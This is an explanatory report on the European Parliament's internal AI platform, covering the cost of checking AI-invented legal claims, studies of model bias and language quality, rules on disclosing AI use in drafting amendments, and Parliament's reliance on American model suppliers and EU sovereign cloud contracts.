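A purely illustrative calculation shows how such costs could grow. Assume that each amendment contains one legal claim, that a lawyer needs 12 minutes to check it, and that each wrong claim takes two more working days to disprove. An eight-hour day has room for 40 quick checks, so for *N* amendments with an error rate *e*:

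lawyer days = *N* ÷ 40 + 2 × *e* × *N*

| Amendments | No errors | 1% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 days | 45 days | 125 days |
| 3,000 | 75 days | 135 days | 375 days |

Better models would not necessarily reduce the lawyers' work. If the error rate fell from 5% to 2.5% while AI tripled the number of amendments from 1,000 to 3,000, the total would rise from 125 to 225 days. Even with no errors, the lawyers would still need 75 days for the quick checks, because they couldn't know in advance that every claim was right.

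The two-day figure strongly affects these totals and is probably too high for a typical error. Chiocchetti had good reason to choose a striking case, and an invented regulation takes only minutes to detect. If disproving a claim took two hours on average, 1,000 amendments with a 5% error rate would need about 38 days, most of them for quick checks. In practice, lawyers are unlikely to check every amendment this closely, so some errors would reach the rapporteur, the other political groups or the translators, and a few might end up in the committee's text.

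### Do the models lean politically?

The closest evidence comes from *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025), which tested how well models predict MEPs' votes. The study linked about 22,000 speeches in Parliament to the speakers' recorded votes. Five models were given a speech and its topic, and were asked to vote as that MEP would. The test set contained 1,548 votes, half for and half against.

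Llama 3.2 predicted 67% of the votes correctly and Mistral Large 75%. Assuming that each MEP would vote the way their political group usually does would have been right 65% of the time, and assuming that they would vote with the group's majority on that particular text would have been right 88% of the time. The other models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The models predicted the votes of left-leaning and centrist groups more accurately than those of the far left and far right. Yang and colleagues conclude that all five have a "left–centrist bias". Naming the MEP's political group in the prompt improved the predictions for the far left and far right.

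The models may predict centrist groups better because those groups state their position more clearly or vote more predictably, so the results do not establish that the models favour centrist policies. Llama was much better at identifying votes in favour than votes against, which suggests that it answered "for" too often. Centrist groups tend to be part of the majority and vote in favour, so answering "for" too often could by itself make a model look centrist. The models were also more accurate for the far right than for the far left, which is hard to explain as a simple left-wing lean.

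The evidence of gender bias is clearer, because the researchers used the same speeches and changed only the description of the speaker. Mistral Large predicted 78% of the votes correctly when they labelled every MEP as male, but 71% when they labelled every MEP as female.

These findings may not apply to the platform. The Llama model in this study has only three billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop, and Parliament probably uses larger or newer versions.

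Parliament could test its own models more directly by asking them to vote on a set of texts and comparing their answers with each political group's votes. It already publishes the roll-call votes needed for this comparison. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and de Jong, 2026) describes tests of this kind built from 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. The choice of texts would affect the result, since parties propose motions on subjects that suit them.

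A model's political lean would probably do the most harm in summaries. An MEP from the far left or far right would notice if a draft speech sounded too moderate, but an assistant who had not read a Commission proposal would have no reason to suspect that a summary had left out the main objection to it.

### Quality across the 24 official languages

Open-weight models tend to be much weaker than the best closed ones in the EU's smaller languages. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play 14 dialogue games in all 24 official languages and six others. In one game, a model had to describe a word without using certain related words. Each model played 400 rounds in nearly every language and was scored from 0 to 100 on how often it followed the rules to the end and how well it played.

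| Language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 84.4 | 54.6 |
| German | 90.7 | 85.5 | 49.4 |
| Romanian | 74.1 | 73.0 | 36.0 |
| Irish | 84.9 | 76.3 | 19.3 |
| Maltese | 92.0 | 75.6 | 12.3 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 beat all seven open-weight models in every official language. It is not certain that any of the three models in the table is on the platform, but the platform does have Claude Sonnet and Mistral Small, which are smaller relatives of Claude Opus and Mistral Large.

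The games measure conversation and reasoning more than legal drafting, and each model played only one series per language. Among the EU languages, native speakers checked the translated instructions only in German, Greek and Hungarian. GPT-5.4's surprisingly low score in Romanian could therefore reflect a problem with the test.

*Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025) is a test of Irish grammar that covers the three model families Parliament runs locally. It has 1,020 pairs of sentences, one correct and one with a grammatical error, and models are asked to pick the correct one. For example, Irish normally puts the verb first, so "Labhróidh Liam amárach" ("Liam will speak tomorrow") is right and "Liam labhróidh amárach" is wrong.

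Three native speakers averaged 90.1% on the test, and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and both GPT-OSS models scored close to 50%, no better than guessing. The test may understate what the models can do, since Llama rose from 47.2% to 68.7% after seeing five examples, and the researchers limited the reasoning of GPT-5 and GPT-OSS. Still, an MEP's office working in Irish would have good reason to have a fluent speaker check anything the local models write.

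Such an office faces a harder choice than one working in English, because the external models are better at its language but it should not send them confidential drafts. Fine-tuning could help, at least for translation. In Lorini and colleagues' study, Irish and Maltese improved the most. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the official wording, the best fine-tuned EuroLLM reached 63 in Irish and 72 in Maltese, compared with 51 and 53 for Claude.

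Language also affects how much text a model can process. Hakimov and colleagues found that Finnish, Estonian and Maltese need roughly twice as many tokens as English for the same content. A Finnish assistant could therefore fit only about half as much of a long law into a prompt of the same size. Across all the models, the median non-English language cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower.

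The Commission's translation department has begun to build a better benchmark, EU MMLU, for comparing models in EU languages. It has more than 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which professional translators and students translated without starting from an AI version. The first release covers 16 official languages, Slator reports, and the department plans to add the other eight. Parliament could test all five of its models on EU MMLU, but would need a separate test to find out whether any can draft a usable amendment in Maltese.

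## What rules apply when MEPs and staff use AI?

Parliament's staff must label work they produce with AI and keep sensitive information out of public chatbots. MEPs don't have to disclose their use of AI, so they can table an amendment written entirely by a chatbot without telling the other members, the translators or the public. The administration is preparing new guidelines for members, but no report of their adoption had appeared by early December 2026. Making the guidelines binding on MEPs may require a vote of the whole Parliament.

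The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to Parliament. However, its rule on labelling published AI-generated text has an exception that would cover almost any amendment an MEP has properly reviewed before tabling it.

### The 2024 guidelines for staff

The rules for staff are guidelines that the Secretary-General approved on 16 April 2024. Stanciuc says staff must label AI-assisted work, while Kitson says they must disclose the use of AI for work, which could be broader. For example, an official who asks ChatGPT to explain a term in fisheries law and then writes a briefing unaided has used AI for work, but the briefing contains no AI-written text. Neither Stanciuc nor Kitson explains whether the official must label that briefing, or whether using a chatbot to correct spelling requires a label.

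No public copy of the guidelines had turned up by early December 2026. Two other internal documents on AI are public, and Parliament named both in its 2024 reply to Nielsen. One is the Secretary-General's note on the governance framework of March 2024. The other is a note from the head of DG ITEC to a Bureau working party, titled "Guidelines for the responsible use of Artificial Intelligence in the European Parliament". Despite its title, this note is probably not the staff rules, because its reference number belongs to a series that Parliament was using around 2020, well before ChatGPT.

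Nielsen had asked for any document on how far AI should help members draft laws and amendments. Parliament registered the request seven weeks after the Secretary-General approved the staff guidelines, but its answer did not list the guidelines. They probably contained nothing about members' drafting, which would fit with their covering only staff, though Parliament may have overlooked them.

The staff rules may also change soon, since Le Monde Informatique reports that Parliament is revising them while it works on guidelines for MEPs.

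### Where do parliamentary assistants fall?

Assistants often write the first draft of an amendment, so it matters whether they count as staff, which depends on their contract. Accredited assistants work at Parliament's sites, mainly in Brussels. The MEP chooses them, but they have a contract with Parliament under EU staff law. Local assistants work in the MEP's home country under that country's employment law.

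| Person | Employment | Must they label AI-assisted work? |
|---|---|---|
| MEP | Elected, not employed | No |
| Official in the administration | Parliament, under EU staff law | Yes |
| Political group employee | EU staff law, working for the group | Probably |
| Accredited assistant | Parliament, under EU staff law | Probably |
| Local assistant | National employment law | Probably not |

The "probably" entries are inferences from these contracts, because press accounts of the guidelines mention only "staff". Accredited assistants have a clearer duty over confidential material, because EU staff law forbids officials to disclose unpublished information they receive through their work and extends this rule to accredited assistants. An assistant who pasted another group's confidential compromise text into a personal ChatGPT account could therefore face disciplinary action even if the AI guidelines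 did not apply.

However, a label on an assistant's draft may not reach the committee. Suppose an accredited assistant uses Llama to draft an amendment about unsprayed strips along rivers and adds a note saying so. The MEP reads the draft, changes two words, deletes the note and tables the amendment. The assistant has followed the staff rules and the MEP has broken none, but the committee doesn't know that AI was involved. The assistant is also in a poor position to object, since an MEP can ask Parliament to end an assistant's contract for loss of trust.

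### What Metsola and Chiocchetti said in November 2026

Parliament's President, Roberta Metsola, and its Secretary-General, Alessandro Chiocchetti, spoke at the event on AI in legislative work on 4 November 2026. Metsola told MEPs that drafting an amendment with AI "cannot replace fundamentally the constructive debate with a colleague" (Griera, 2026, *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws*, Politico). She also warned that legal research with AI was no substitute for judgement on hard decisions.

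The point about debate applies to amendments because many are opening offers in negotiations over a compromise. An MEP who does not know why an AI-drafted amendment is worded as it is will find it hard to defend, and may not notice when a colleague's small change removes the part that mattered.

Metsola accepts that AI can help draft amendments, according to Kitson's article, although its headline has the President warning "against using AI to draft laws". Metsola wanted elected members to remain responsible and the public to know when AI has played a part, so that voters can hold lawmakers to account.

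Chiocchetti took a similar line. Drafting and reviewing laws must remain the job of MEPs, he said, and he illustrated the danger with the wrong legal advice that took Parliament's lawyers two days to disprove. He announced that the administration would soon present new guidelines to Parliament's leadership, which probably means the Bureau. Stanciuc lists three ideas behind them:

- Be open about using AI.
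- Never put sensitive files into a public tool.
- Check all work before it goes out.

The rule on sensitive files leaves a gap for the platform's external models. Unlike ChatGPT's website, an OpenAI model that only Parliament's own people can reach, through EPGenAI Hub, is arguably not a public tool, but the prompt still goes to an outside company. Read literally, the rule would let an MEP's assistant give Claude Sonnet an unfinished compromise through the platform. The guidelines could close this gap by stating which models people may use for which documents.

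A rule on disclosing AI use needs a threshold for when a label is required. If the rule covers every use, including machine translation and spelling correction, most documents will carry a label and readers will soon ignore it. If it covers only text written entirely by a model, a parliamentary assistant can avoid it by rewriting a sentence. A workable rule might require a label when AI produced the substance of a proposal or its legal justification, though people would still disagree about individual cases.

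The duty to check would be the most effective rule against invented laws, because an office that looks up every regulation it cites will catch any that do not exist.

Kitson's article describes new guidelines that the administration is still working on, although its subheading says they "require" verification and disclosure. No final text had appeared by early December.

### Why binding MEPs may require new Rules of Procedure

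The Secretary-General can give instructions to the administration's staff, but MEPs do not work for him. The Bureau, whose members are MEPs, has more authority over them. It could probably set conditions for using EPGenAI Hub and withdraw access from an MEP who ignored them. Such conditions would not cover an amendment an MEP wrote with ChatGPT on a private phone.

A general duty to disclose AI help would add a condition to tabling amendments, asking questions and giving speeches. Parliament regulates these activities in its Rules of Procedure, which bind all members. This is probably why Stanciuc and Kitson both report that Parliament "may" have to amend the Rules to make the guidelines binding. It can still adopt them as recommendations without amending the Rules.

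Any MEP can propose a change to the Rules. The Committee on Constitutional Affairs examines the proposal and decides whether to submit it to the plenary. There it needs the votes of a majority of all members, which is 361 when all 720 seats are filled, so absences and abstentions have the same effect as votes against. Parliament does not need the Council's or the Commission's agreement. A change normally takes effect at the start of the next plenary session.

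Parliament has used this procedure before to make its members disclose information. MEPs tightened the Rules in September 2023, after Belgian police made arrests in December 2022 in a corruption case over alleged payments from Qatar and Morocco to people in Parliament. Since then, all members have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists about parliamentary business, and rapporteurs have had to list who gave them input on a report. If Parliament required members to disclose AI help, rapporteurs could do so in the same list. But a binding rule on AI is unlikely to come quickly, since the 2023 reform took nine months even after a major scandal.

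### The resolution of 12 November 2026

Eight days after the event, the plenary adopted its resolution on the institutional aspects of AI. MEPs want AI in the EU institutions to remain "human-centred, subject to human oversight, and aligned with EU values", according to EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026). They accept that AI can help with evidence-based policymaking and with simplifying and evaluating EU law, but say it must never replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions.

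These principles allow nearly everything people are likely to do with EPGenAI Hub. An MEP can use a model to draft an amendment, for example, as long as MEPs make the political decisions about whether to table it and how to vote on it. The resolution would rule out a system that accepted or rejected amendments by itself, which nobody has proposed. MEPs also asked the institutions to prioritise European tools, which would affect the platform more directly.

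The main practical proposal is a "European Parliament AI observatory", a permanent unit within the administration that would help all committees evaluate AI laws and study AI's effects on democracy and the balance between the EU institutions. It would draw on existing staff and expertise. The rapporteur, the Greek MEP Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, proposed it in his March 2026 draft, *Σχέδιο έκθεσης σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Kefalogiannis, 2026).

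Under the draft, the observatory could also help monitor the AI systems that Parliament itself uses, presumably including EPGenAI Hub. This would cover who is accountable for the systems and whether anyone can explain their results. If the final text kept this task, MEPs could regularly get information about a platform on which the administration has published very little. However, the observatory would be part of that administration, and Kefalogiannis did not intend it to have regulatory or enforcement powers. It could report problems, such as the platform inventing too many laws, but someone else would have to act on them.

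The Constitutional Affairs Committee backed the report in October, according to Cretalive's *Υπερψηφίστηκε η έκθεση Κεφαλογιάννη για τις συνταγματικές πτυχές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026). The text changed considerably between the March draft and the plenary vote. For example, the draft contains neither the warning against automated political decisions nor the call to add new rights to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

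One of those rights is "algorithmic transparency", which The Brussels Times explains as clearer information about how automated systems make or influence decisions. MEPs would be consistent if they applied this to their own amendments. But the March draft does not call on them to disclose AI help, and neither news account mentions such a duty in the adopted version. The committee that prepared the resolution would also have to examine any change to the Rules, so it missed an obvious opportunity to raise the subject.

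The resolution does not bind the Commission, the Council or Parliament's administration, because it is an own-initiative resolution, in which Parliament sets out its views without a legislative proposal to decide on. COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) says that another text of this type has no "immediate legal consequences". The administration serves the MEPs who voted for the resolution, so it may still comply, and it could set up a small observatory without new legislation.

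### Which AI Act duties reach Parliament?

The AI Act applies to EU institutions as well as companies and national authorities. It calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer", and Parliament will be one when its staff use the platform. Parliament may also be a "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even if only for internal use. It is building EPGenAI Hub under its own name, although it did not train the Llama and Claude models that the platform uses.

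The Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment but not drafting laws, so an MEP who used the platform to rank applicants for an assistant's job could raise much harder legal questions than one who used it to write an amendment.

Parliament and the Council revised the Act in 2026. MEPs approved the changes in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), which describes them as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. Pisonero Hernández wrote in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Council was expected to adopt the text on 29 June. The two duties that matter most for the platform, on training and labelling, date from the original 2024 Act.

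#### Training under Article 4

Article 4 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers and deployers to make their best efforts to ensure that staff, and others who use AI on their behalf, know enough about it, given what those people already know and what they will use the system for. This duty took effect on 2 February 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to replace it with a provision under which the Commission and the member states would only encourage providers and deployers to offer such training. If the final revision followed that proposal, Parliament no longer has a binding duty under Article 4.

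Under the 2024 wording, a workshop on writing better prompts would probably not have been enough for an assistant who handles confidential amendments. The assistant would also have needed to know which models send text outside Parliament, and that a model's output can refer to regulations that do not exist. Article 4 may never have covered MEPs, who are not Parliament's staff and do not table amendments on its behalf. Parliament still has good reason to train them, because they decide what their offices send out.

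#### Labelling under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The Commission's proposal to revise the Act did not change this duty, so it has most likely applied since then.

The exception is broad. A deployer does not need to label a text if a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for its publication. If Parliament's press service drafts a news release with Claude, an editor checks it and Parliament takes responsibility for it, the Act does not require a label. The Act would require labels if the press service published AI summaries that nobody had read.

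The rule may not cover an amendment, because an amendment's main purpose is to change a law, not to inform the public. Even if it does, an MEP who reads the amendment carefully and tables it under their own name can probably rely on the exception. The Act therefore does not give Metsola the openness that the November speech called for. The 2024 staff guidelines appear to go further, since press accounts of them mention no exception for work that a person has checked.

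If Parliament counts as a provider, Article 50 also requires it to make the platform mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. The rule exempts tools that help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's text, which could cover shortening a paragraph but probably not drafting a whole speech. Marking text is difficult in practice because a hidden label in a file disappears when someone copies the words into another document, and a statistical pattern in word choice weakens when someone edits or translates the text.

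#### Who enforces the Act?

The EDPS enforces the AI Act within the EU institutions, in addition to its data protection role. It can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and up to €750,000 for other violations. These are small sums for Parliament, whose 2024 budget was €2.4 billion, but a public finding that it had broken a law it helped write would be embarrassing. An MEP who uses a personal chatbot account may themselves be a deployer under the Act, and it is unclear whether the EDPS or a national authority would be responsible for enforcement in that case.

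### Should MEPs have to disclose AI help?

The politicians quoted most often on the subject have different concerns. Brando Benifei's complaint about "AI slop" is mainly about quality. Barry Andrews sympathises with busy colleagues but worries about elected members handing over a core duty to AI. Metsola is concerned with openness towards voters. None of them calls for a ban in these reported remarks.

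A disclosure rule would address Metsola's concern fairly directly. It would do less to address Andrews' concern, because an MEP who labels a machine-written speech as such has still delegated part of the job. It would help with Benifei's concern only if someone used the labels, for example if lawyers checked the references in labelled amendments first.

The best argument for AI drafting is that MEPs' offices are small. An MEP with a few assistants may have to follow several complicated laws at once. Large political groups have policy advisers who can help, but members outside the groups have much less support. Many MEPs also negotiate in a language that is not their own. A model that turns a rough idea into legal wording could let these offices table an amendment when they would otherwise leave the file to better-staffed colleagues.

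Drafting amendments with AI could also make some MEPs more independent. Interest groups regularly send MEPs ready-made amendments. An MEP who asks a model to put their own idea into legal language may be exercising more judgement than one who tables a lobbyist's text unchanged. It would be hard to defend a rule that made only the MEP who used AI disclose the source of their wording.

Opponents of a binding rule can cite the freedom of the mandate, the principle that MEPs act on their own judgement and take instructions from nobody. In its discharge resolution of April 2026, the European Parliament recalled that members also have "non-liability for votes cast and opinions expressed" while performing their duties. A ban on AI drafting would conflict with the freedom of the mandate more than a duty to disclose AI use, which would still let MEPs propose whatever they like. Non-liability mainly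 protects MEPs from legal proceedings, and Parliament already imposes procedural duties on them, such as publishing their meetings with lobbyists.

A better objection is that an AI label could mislead. MEPs do not have to reveal which sentences an assistant wrote, and they are equally responsible for every sentence. Opponents might dismiss a sound amendment because of its label and overlook a bad one that has none. That would give MEPs a reason to hide their use of AI, particularly if they think others are doing the same.

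Still, AI differs from an assistant because hundreds of offices may use the same few models. A model's tendencies could therefore influence many amendments at once, across political groups that would never share an adviser. Researchers and voters would find this very hard to detect without disclosure. Parliament could reduce the stigma by publishing totals for each committee instead of labelling individual amendments, but voters could not then tell what their own MEP had done.

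A duty to verify legal references looks more useful than a general duty to disclose AI use, at least as a first step. Parliament could require offices to confirm that every law cited in an amendment exists and is in force. This would treat all MEPs alike and address the most obvious errors, and anyone could check compliance in EUR-Lex. However, voters would not learn from it how much of the work their MEP had done.

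### Could Parliament tell if an MEP did not disclose?

A disclosure rule would depend largely on MEPs and staff being honest, because nobody can reliably prove that AI wrote a short text. Software that claims to detect AI writing looks for statistical patterns, and a two-line amendment contains few of them. Legal drafting is also formulaic, so human and machine versions can look much the same. Changing a few words can obscure the patterns further, and translation into other languages removes many of them.

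False accusations would be a serious problem even with a fairly good detector. Let *p* be the share of amendments that AI wrote, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human-written amendments that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged amendments that humans actually wrote is then:

*f* (1 − *p*) ÷ [*f* (1 − *p*) + *d* *p*]

Parliament could hardly discipline an elected member on the evidence of an AI detector alone, because many of the amendments it flagged could be human-written. Suppose the detector catches 80% of AI-written amendments and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These figures are illustrative, and probably generous for such short texts. If AI wrote 300 of 3,000 amendments, the detector would flag 240 of them along with 135 that humans wrote, so 36% of the accusations would be false. If AI wrote 900, the detector would flag 720 correctly and 105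 wrongly, so 13% would be false.

A reference to a law that doesn't exist is better evidence of AI use, but it only reveals users who didn't check their references.

Investigators could learn much more from EPGenAI Hub's logs, if Parliament keeps them and data protection law allows investigators to use them. They could compare a tabled amendment with the text a model had produced the day before. But the logs would cover only the official platform, and anyone who wanted to avoid disclosure could use ChatGPT on a private phone. If Parliament punished MEPs based on the logs, it would penalise only those who used its preferred tool, and encourage others to put confidential drafts into outside ones.

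## How dependent does the platform make Parliament on American companies?

Parliament depends heavily on American companies for the platform's strongest models, and much less for the models it runs on its own servers. OpenAI or Anthropic could cut off access to ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet at any time, by choice or because the US government ordered it. Meta and OpenAI cannot switch off the copies of Llama and GPT-OSS that Parliament has downloaded, but they can stop publishing better versions.

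Losing a language model would do less damage than losing email or document storage. If Claude Sonnet suddenly became unavailable, a parliamentary assistant could give the same draft to another model and would probably get a somewhat worse answer. Parliament would become more dependent if its offices came to rely on the external models for work that no other model on the platform does well.

### Permission, servers and new releases

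A company can withdraw its permission to use a model, stop running the servers the model needs, or stop releasing improved versions. Parliament's exposure to each of these differs across the five models in the July test:

| Model | Permission | Servers | New releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta's own licence, which Meta can end after a breach | Parliament's | Meta decides |
| GPT-OSS | Open licence that OpenAI cannot revoke at will | Parliament's | OpenAI decides |
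| Mistral Small | The same open licence, for recent versions | Parliament's | Mistral decides |
| ChatGPT | A contract | OpenAI's or a cloud company's | OpenAI decides |
| Claude Sonnet | A contract | Anthropic's or a cloud company's | Anthropic decides |

If Parliament reaches Claude Sonnet through Amazon's cloud, as its archive chatbot does, either Anthropic or Amazon could interrupt the service. Suppliers also routinely retire old model versions. Anthropic normally gives at least 60 days' notice. DG ITEC would then have to move to a newer version and repeat its tests, even if everyone was happy with the old one.

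DG ITEC itself decides whether Parliament keeps using a downloaded model. Meta couldn't stop Parliament from running Llama by cutting off access, because the weights are already on Parliament's disks and, like those of any local model, work without a connection to the company that made them. A US export order could stop Meta from publishing the next Llama, but it couldn't delete the copy Parliament already has.

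The downloaded copy would slowly become less useful, though. A model trained before the AI Act's revision in 2026 cannot describe the new text unless someone adds it to the prompt. If researchers found a new way to manipulate the model with instructions hidden in a document, Meta might fix the problem only in a later version. The copy would also fall further behind newer models.

Parliament could make some improvements to open models itself, since its published version of EuroLLM shows that it has people who can adapt one to legislative work. But training a much stronger model costs far more than adapting one to EU terminology, and leading companies spend more on such training than DG ITEC spends in a year.

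### What do the licences allow?

GPT-OSS and recent versions of Mistral Small come with the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence. It lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially, and its copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable. It does not exclude users in the EU. OpenAI adds a short usage policy that essentially asks users to obey the law. An earlier version of Mistral Small, released in September 2024, had a research licence that did not cover ordinary commercial use.

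Meta's licence for Llama is more restrictive. Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, and if they break the terms, Meta can end the licence and require them to delete the model. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission, but this rule doesn't affect Parliament.

The terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, are a bigger problem. Meta does not license it to individuals living in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. The same exclusion applies to the Llama 3.2 models that can process images. End users in the EU may still use a product that contains one of these models, but Parliament is building such a product.

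The exclusion covers individuals and companies, so read literally it may not apply to Parliament. A cautious lawyer would still not rely on that reading, since the terms were clearly meant to keep organisations in the EU from running these models themselves. Text-only models such as Llama 3.3, from December 2024, are not excluded. If DG ITEC took the cautious view, the platform's Llama model may be nearly two years old.

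Meta is unlikely to sue the European Parliament for using its model, but running a model whose licence excludes European companies would be awkward for an institution that helped write the AI Act. DG ITEC could avoid this problem by using only the two Apache-licensed models.

### The switch to Qwant and the review of the models

The platform's use of American models is in tension with Parliament's own policy. On 4 June 2026, Parliament replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant as the default in its browsers. A spokesperson described the change as part of wider efforts at "reducing EP reliance on non-EU digital tools" (Foo, 2026, *EU Parliament to switch to French search engine from Google*).

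Staff can still choose a search engine other than Qwant, the new default. The change covers only Microsoft Edge and Mozilla Firefox, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament to use French search engine Qwant by default* (2026), because those are the browsers Parliament installs. Both are American, and Qwant has long bought some of its search results from Microsoft.

Six weeks later, news came that four of the platform's five models were American. The Next Web calls this "an awkward contradiction", and Monitor finds it at least somewhat ironic. The criticism is fair, but a European-only choice would limit users much more on the AI platform than in search. Someone who dislikes Qwant's results can return to Google in a few clicks. If Parliament offered only Mistral Small, people who needed a stronger model would have to leave the platform.

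In a July statement reported by The Next Web, Parliament's press service said the list of models was under review and pointed to open-source and "EU sovereign" models from the Commission's new cloud suppliers. It did not promise to replace the American models. Llama and GPT-OSS are "open-source" in the loose sense many people use, so Parliament could keep both after the review without contradicting the statement. The plenary's resolution of 12 November, which favours European tools, puts more pressure on the administration to go further.

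### How did the Commission score cloud companies' sovereignty?

The press service was almost certainly referring to four "sovereign cloud" contracts, which let EU institutions rent computing from companies that meet minimum standards of independence from foreign control. The Commission opened the tender in October 2025 and announced the winners in April 2026. *Multiple Sourcing of EU Sovereign IaaS/PaaS Cloud Services* (Publications Office of the EU, 2026), the official award notice, is dated 17 June, only a month before the reports about the platform. This may explain why none of the platform's models had yet come through these contracts.

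The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) rates a service on eight objectives. These range from who owns the company and which laws apply to it to where its hardware and software come from. For each objective, the service gets one of five levels, known as SEAL levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Non-EU companies have exclusive control, under non-EU law |
| SEAL-1 | EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce |
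| SEAL-2 | EU law is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain |
| SEAL-3 | Non-EU companies have only marginal control |
| SEAL-4 | The EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies |

A service's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective, so it cannot make up for weak legal protection with a green data centre. Bidders needed at least SEAL-2. The Commission then ranked those that qualified partly by a separate sovereignty score:

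sovereignty score = sum over the eight objectives of (points ÷ maximum points) × weight

Supply chain has the largest weight, at 20%. Strategic, operational and technological sovereignty count for 15% each. Legal protection, data and AI, and security count for 10% each, and environmental sustainability for 5%.

CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers, objected that legal jurisdiction counted for too little at 10% of the sovereignty score, according to The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026). The arithmetic partly supports CISPE. A bidder that got only half the legal points would lose five of the score's 100 points. The sovereignty score was one part of the quality mark, which made up 70% of the final result, so the bidder would lose at most 3.5 points overall.

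The Commission argues in its defence that other parts of the tender already contained legal safeguards, and that the minimum level takes priority over the score. But the minimum is fairly low. The requirements table in its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* allows a SEAL-2 service "limited exposure" to measures such as export controls. If a SEAL-2 provider lost access to the underlying foreign technology, its service would keep running but would stop receiving updates and security patches. Parliament would be in much the same position with a downloaded Llama if Meta stopped releasing new versions.

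No bidder could realistically reach SEAL-4. The guidance says this level is not relevant at present because Europe depends on foreign suppliers for chips and other hardware. Parliament's own servers probably depend on foreign suppliers too, since American companies, especially Nvidia, design most of the processors used for AI.

### Who won, and which AI models can they supply?

The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) names four winners:

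- Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with the French companies OVHcloud and CleverCloud, reached SEAL-3.
- STACKIT, the cloud business of the German group that owns Lidl, reached SEAL-3.
- Scaleway, owned by the French telecoms group Iliad, reached SEAL-3.
- Proximus of Belgium, with S3NS, Clarence and the AI company Mistral, reached SEAL-2.

S3NS is a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French defence company Thales, which controls it. European companies run the service, but on Google's technology. That technology probably explains why this group has the lowest rating of the winners, although it is the only one that includes a well-known European developer of language models, Mistral. A group's overall level reflects its weakest point, so the rating doesn't mean that Mistral's models are less sovereign than the other groups' services.

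The Commission does not list any AI models that the winners will supply. The contracts cover computing infrastructure and ready-made services on which institutions can run their own software. Parliament could presumably rent GPUs from STACKIT and install Mistral Small or GPT-OSS on them, or buy access to Mistral's models through Proximus. The guidance requires "EU design AI" for SEAL-3 on data and AI, which suggests that the other three groups can also offer some European AI.

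A sovereign cloud can still run American models. Scaleway and OVHcloud have both sold access to American open-weight models that run on their servers. If Parliament ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS on Scaleway, it would no longer depend on American servers, but it would still depend on OpenAI to publish the next version. Claude Sonnet could run there only if Anthropic agreed.

Any model rented from the four providers would still be external, so confidential drafts would belong on a local model even if the external one were French and hosted in a French data centre.

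### Can Parliament buy through these contracts?

Parliament can very probably use the cloud contracts. The Commission says they are for the EU's "institutions, bodies, offices and agencies", which include Parliament, and the press service had no other obvious reason to mention them. The tender took place within a larger purchasing system called Cloud III, which only listed buyers can use. Parliament's listing is a formality, but it is hard to confirm because the European Commission's *Dynamic Purchasing System for Cloud Services (CLOUD III DPS)* (2024) leaves the list to the tender documents.

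Parliament has bought cloud services through the Commission before. According to ITPro's *European Commission tenders for first cloud services*, it was one of the institutions due to share the Commission's first cloud contracts. It also got access to Claude for use in Archibot through a Commission contract with Amazon.

Institutions will hold a small competition among the four winners for each project, according to a Scaleway statement in StorageNewsletter's *Scaleway Selected by the European Commission to Deliver a Sovereign Public Cloud* (2026). DG ITEC could, for instance, ask all four to quote a price for running a strong open-weight model in the EU without storing prompts, and compare the models' answers in all 24 languages.

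All the EU institutions together can spend at most €180 million through the four contracts over six years, about what DG ITEC alone had for 2024. That would easily pay for a chatbot, but it is too little to move most of the institutions' computing away from American companies.

### The American export order of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign cloud and AI companies. The proposal warns that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors could disrupt service provision". It reports that three non-EU companies control over 70% of Europe's cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

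An example followed nine days later, on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. The legal site Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI, the platform's other external supplier, initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request.

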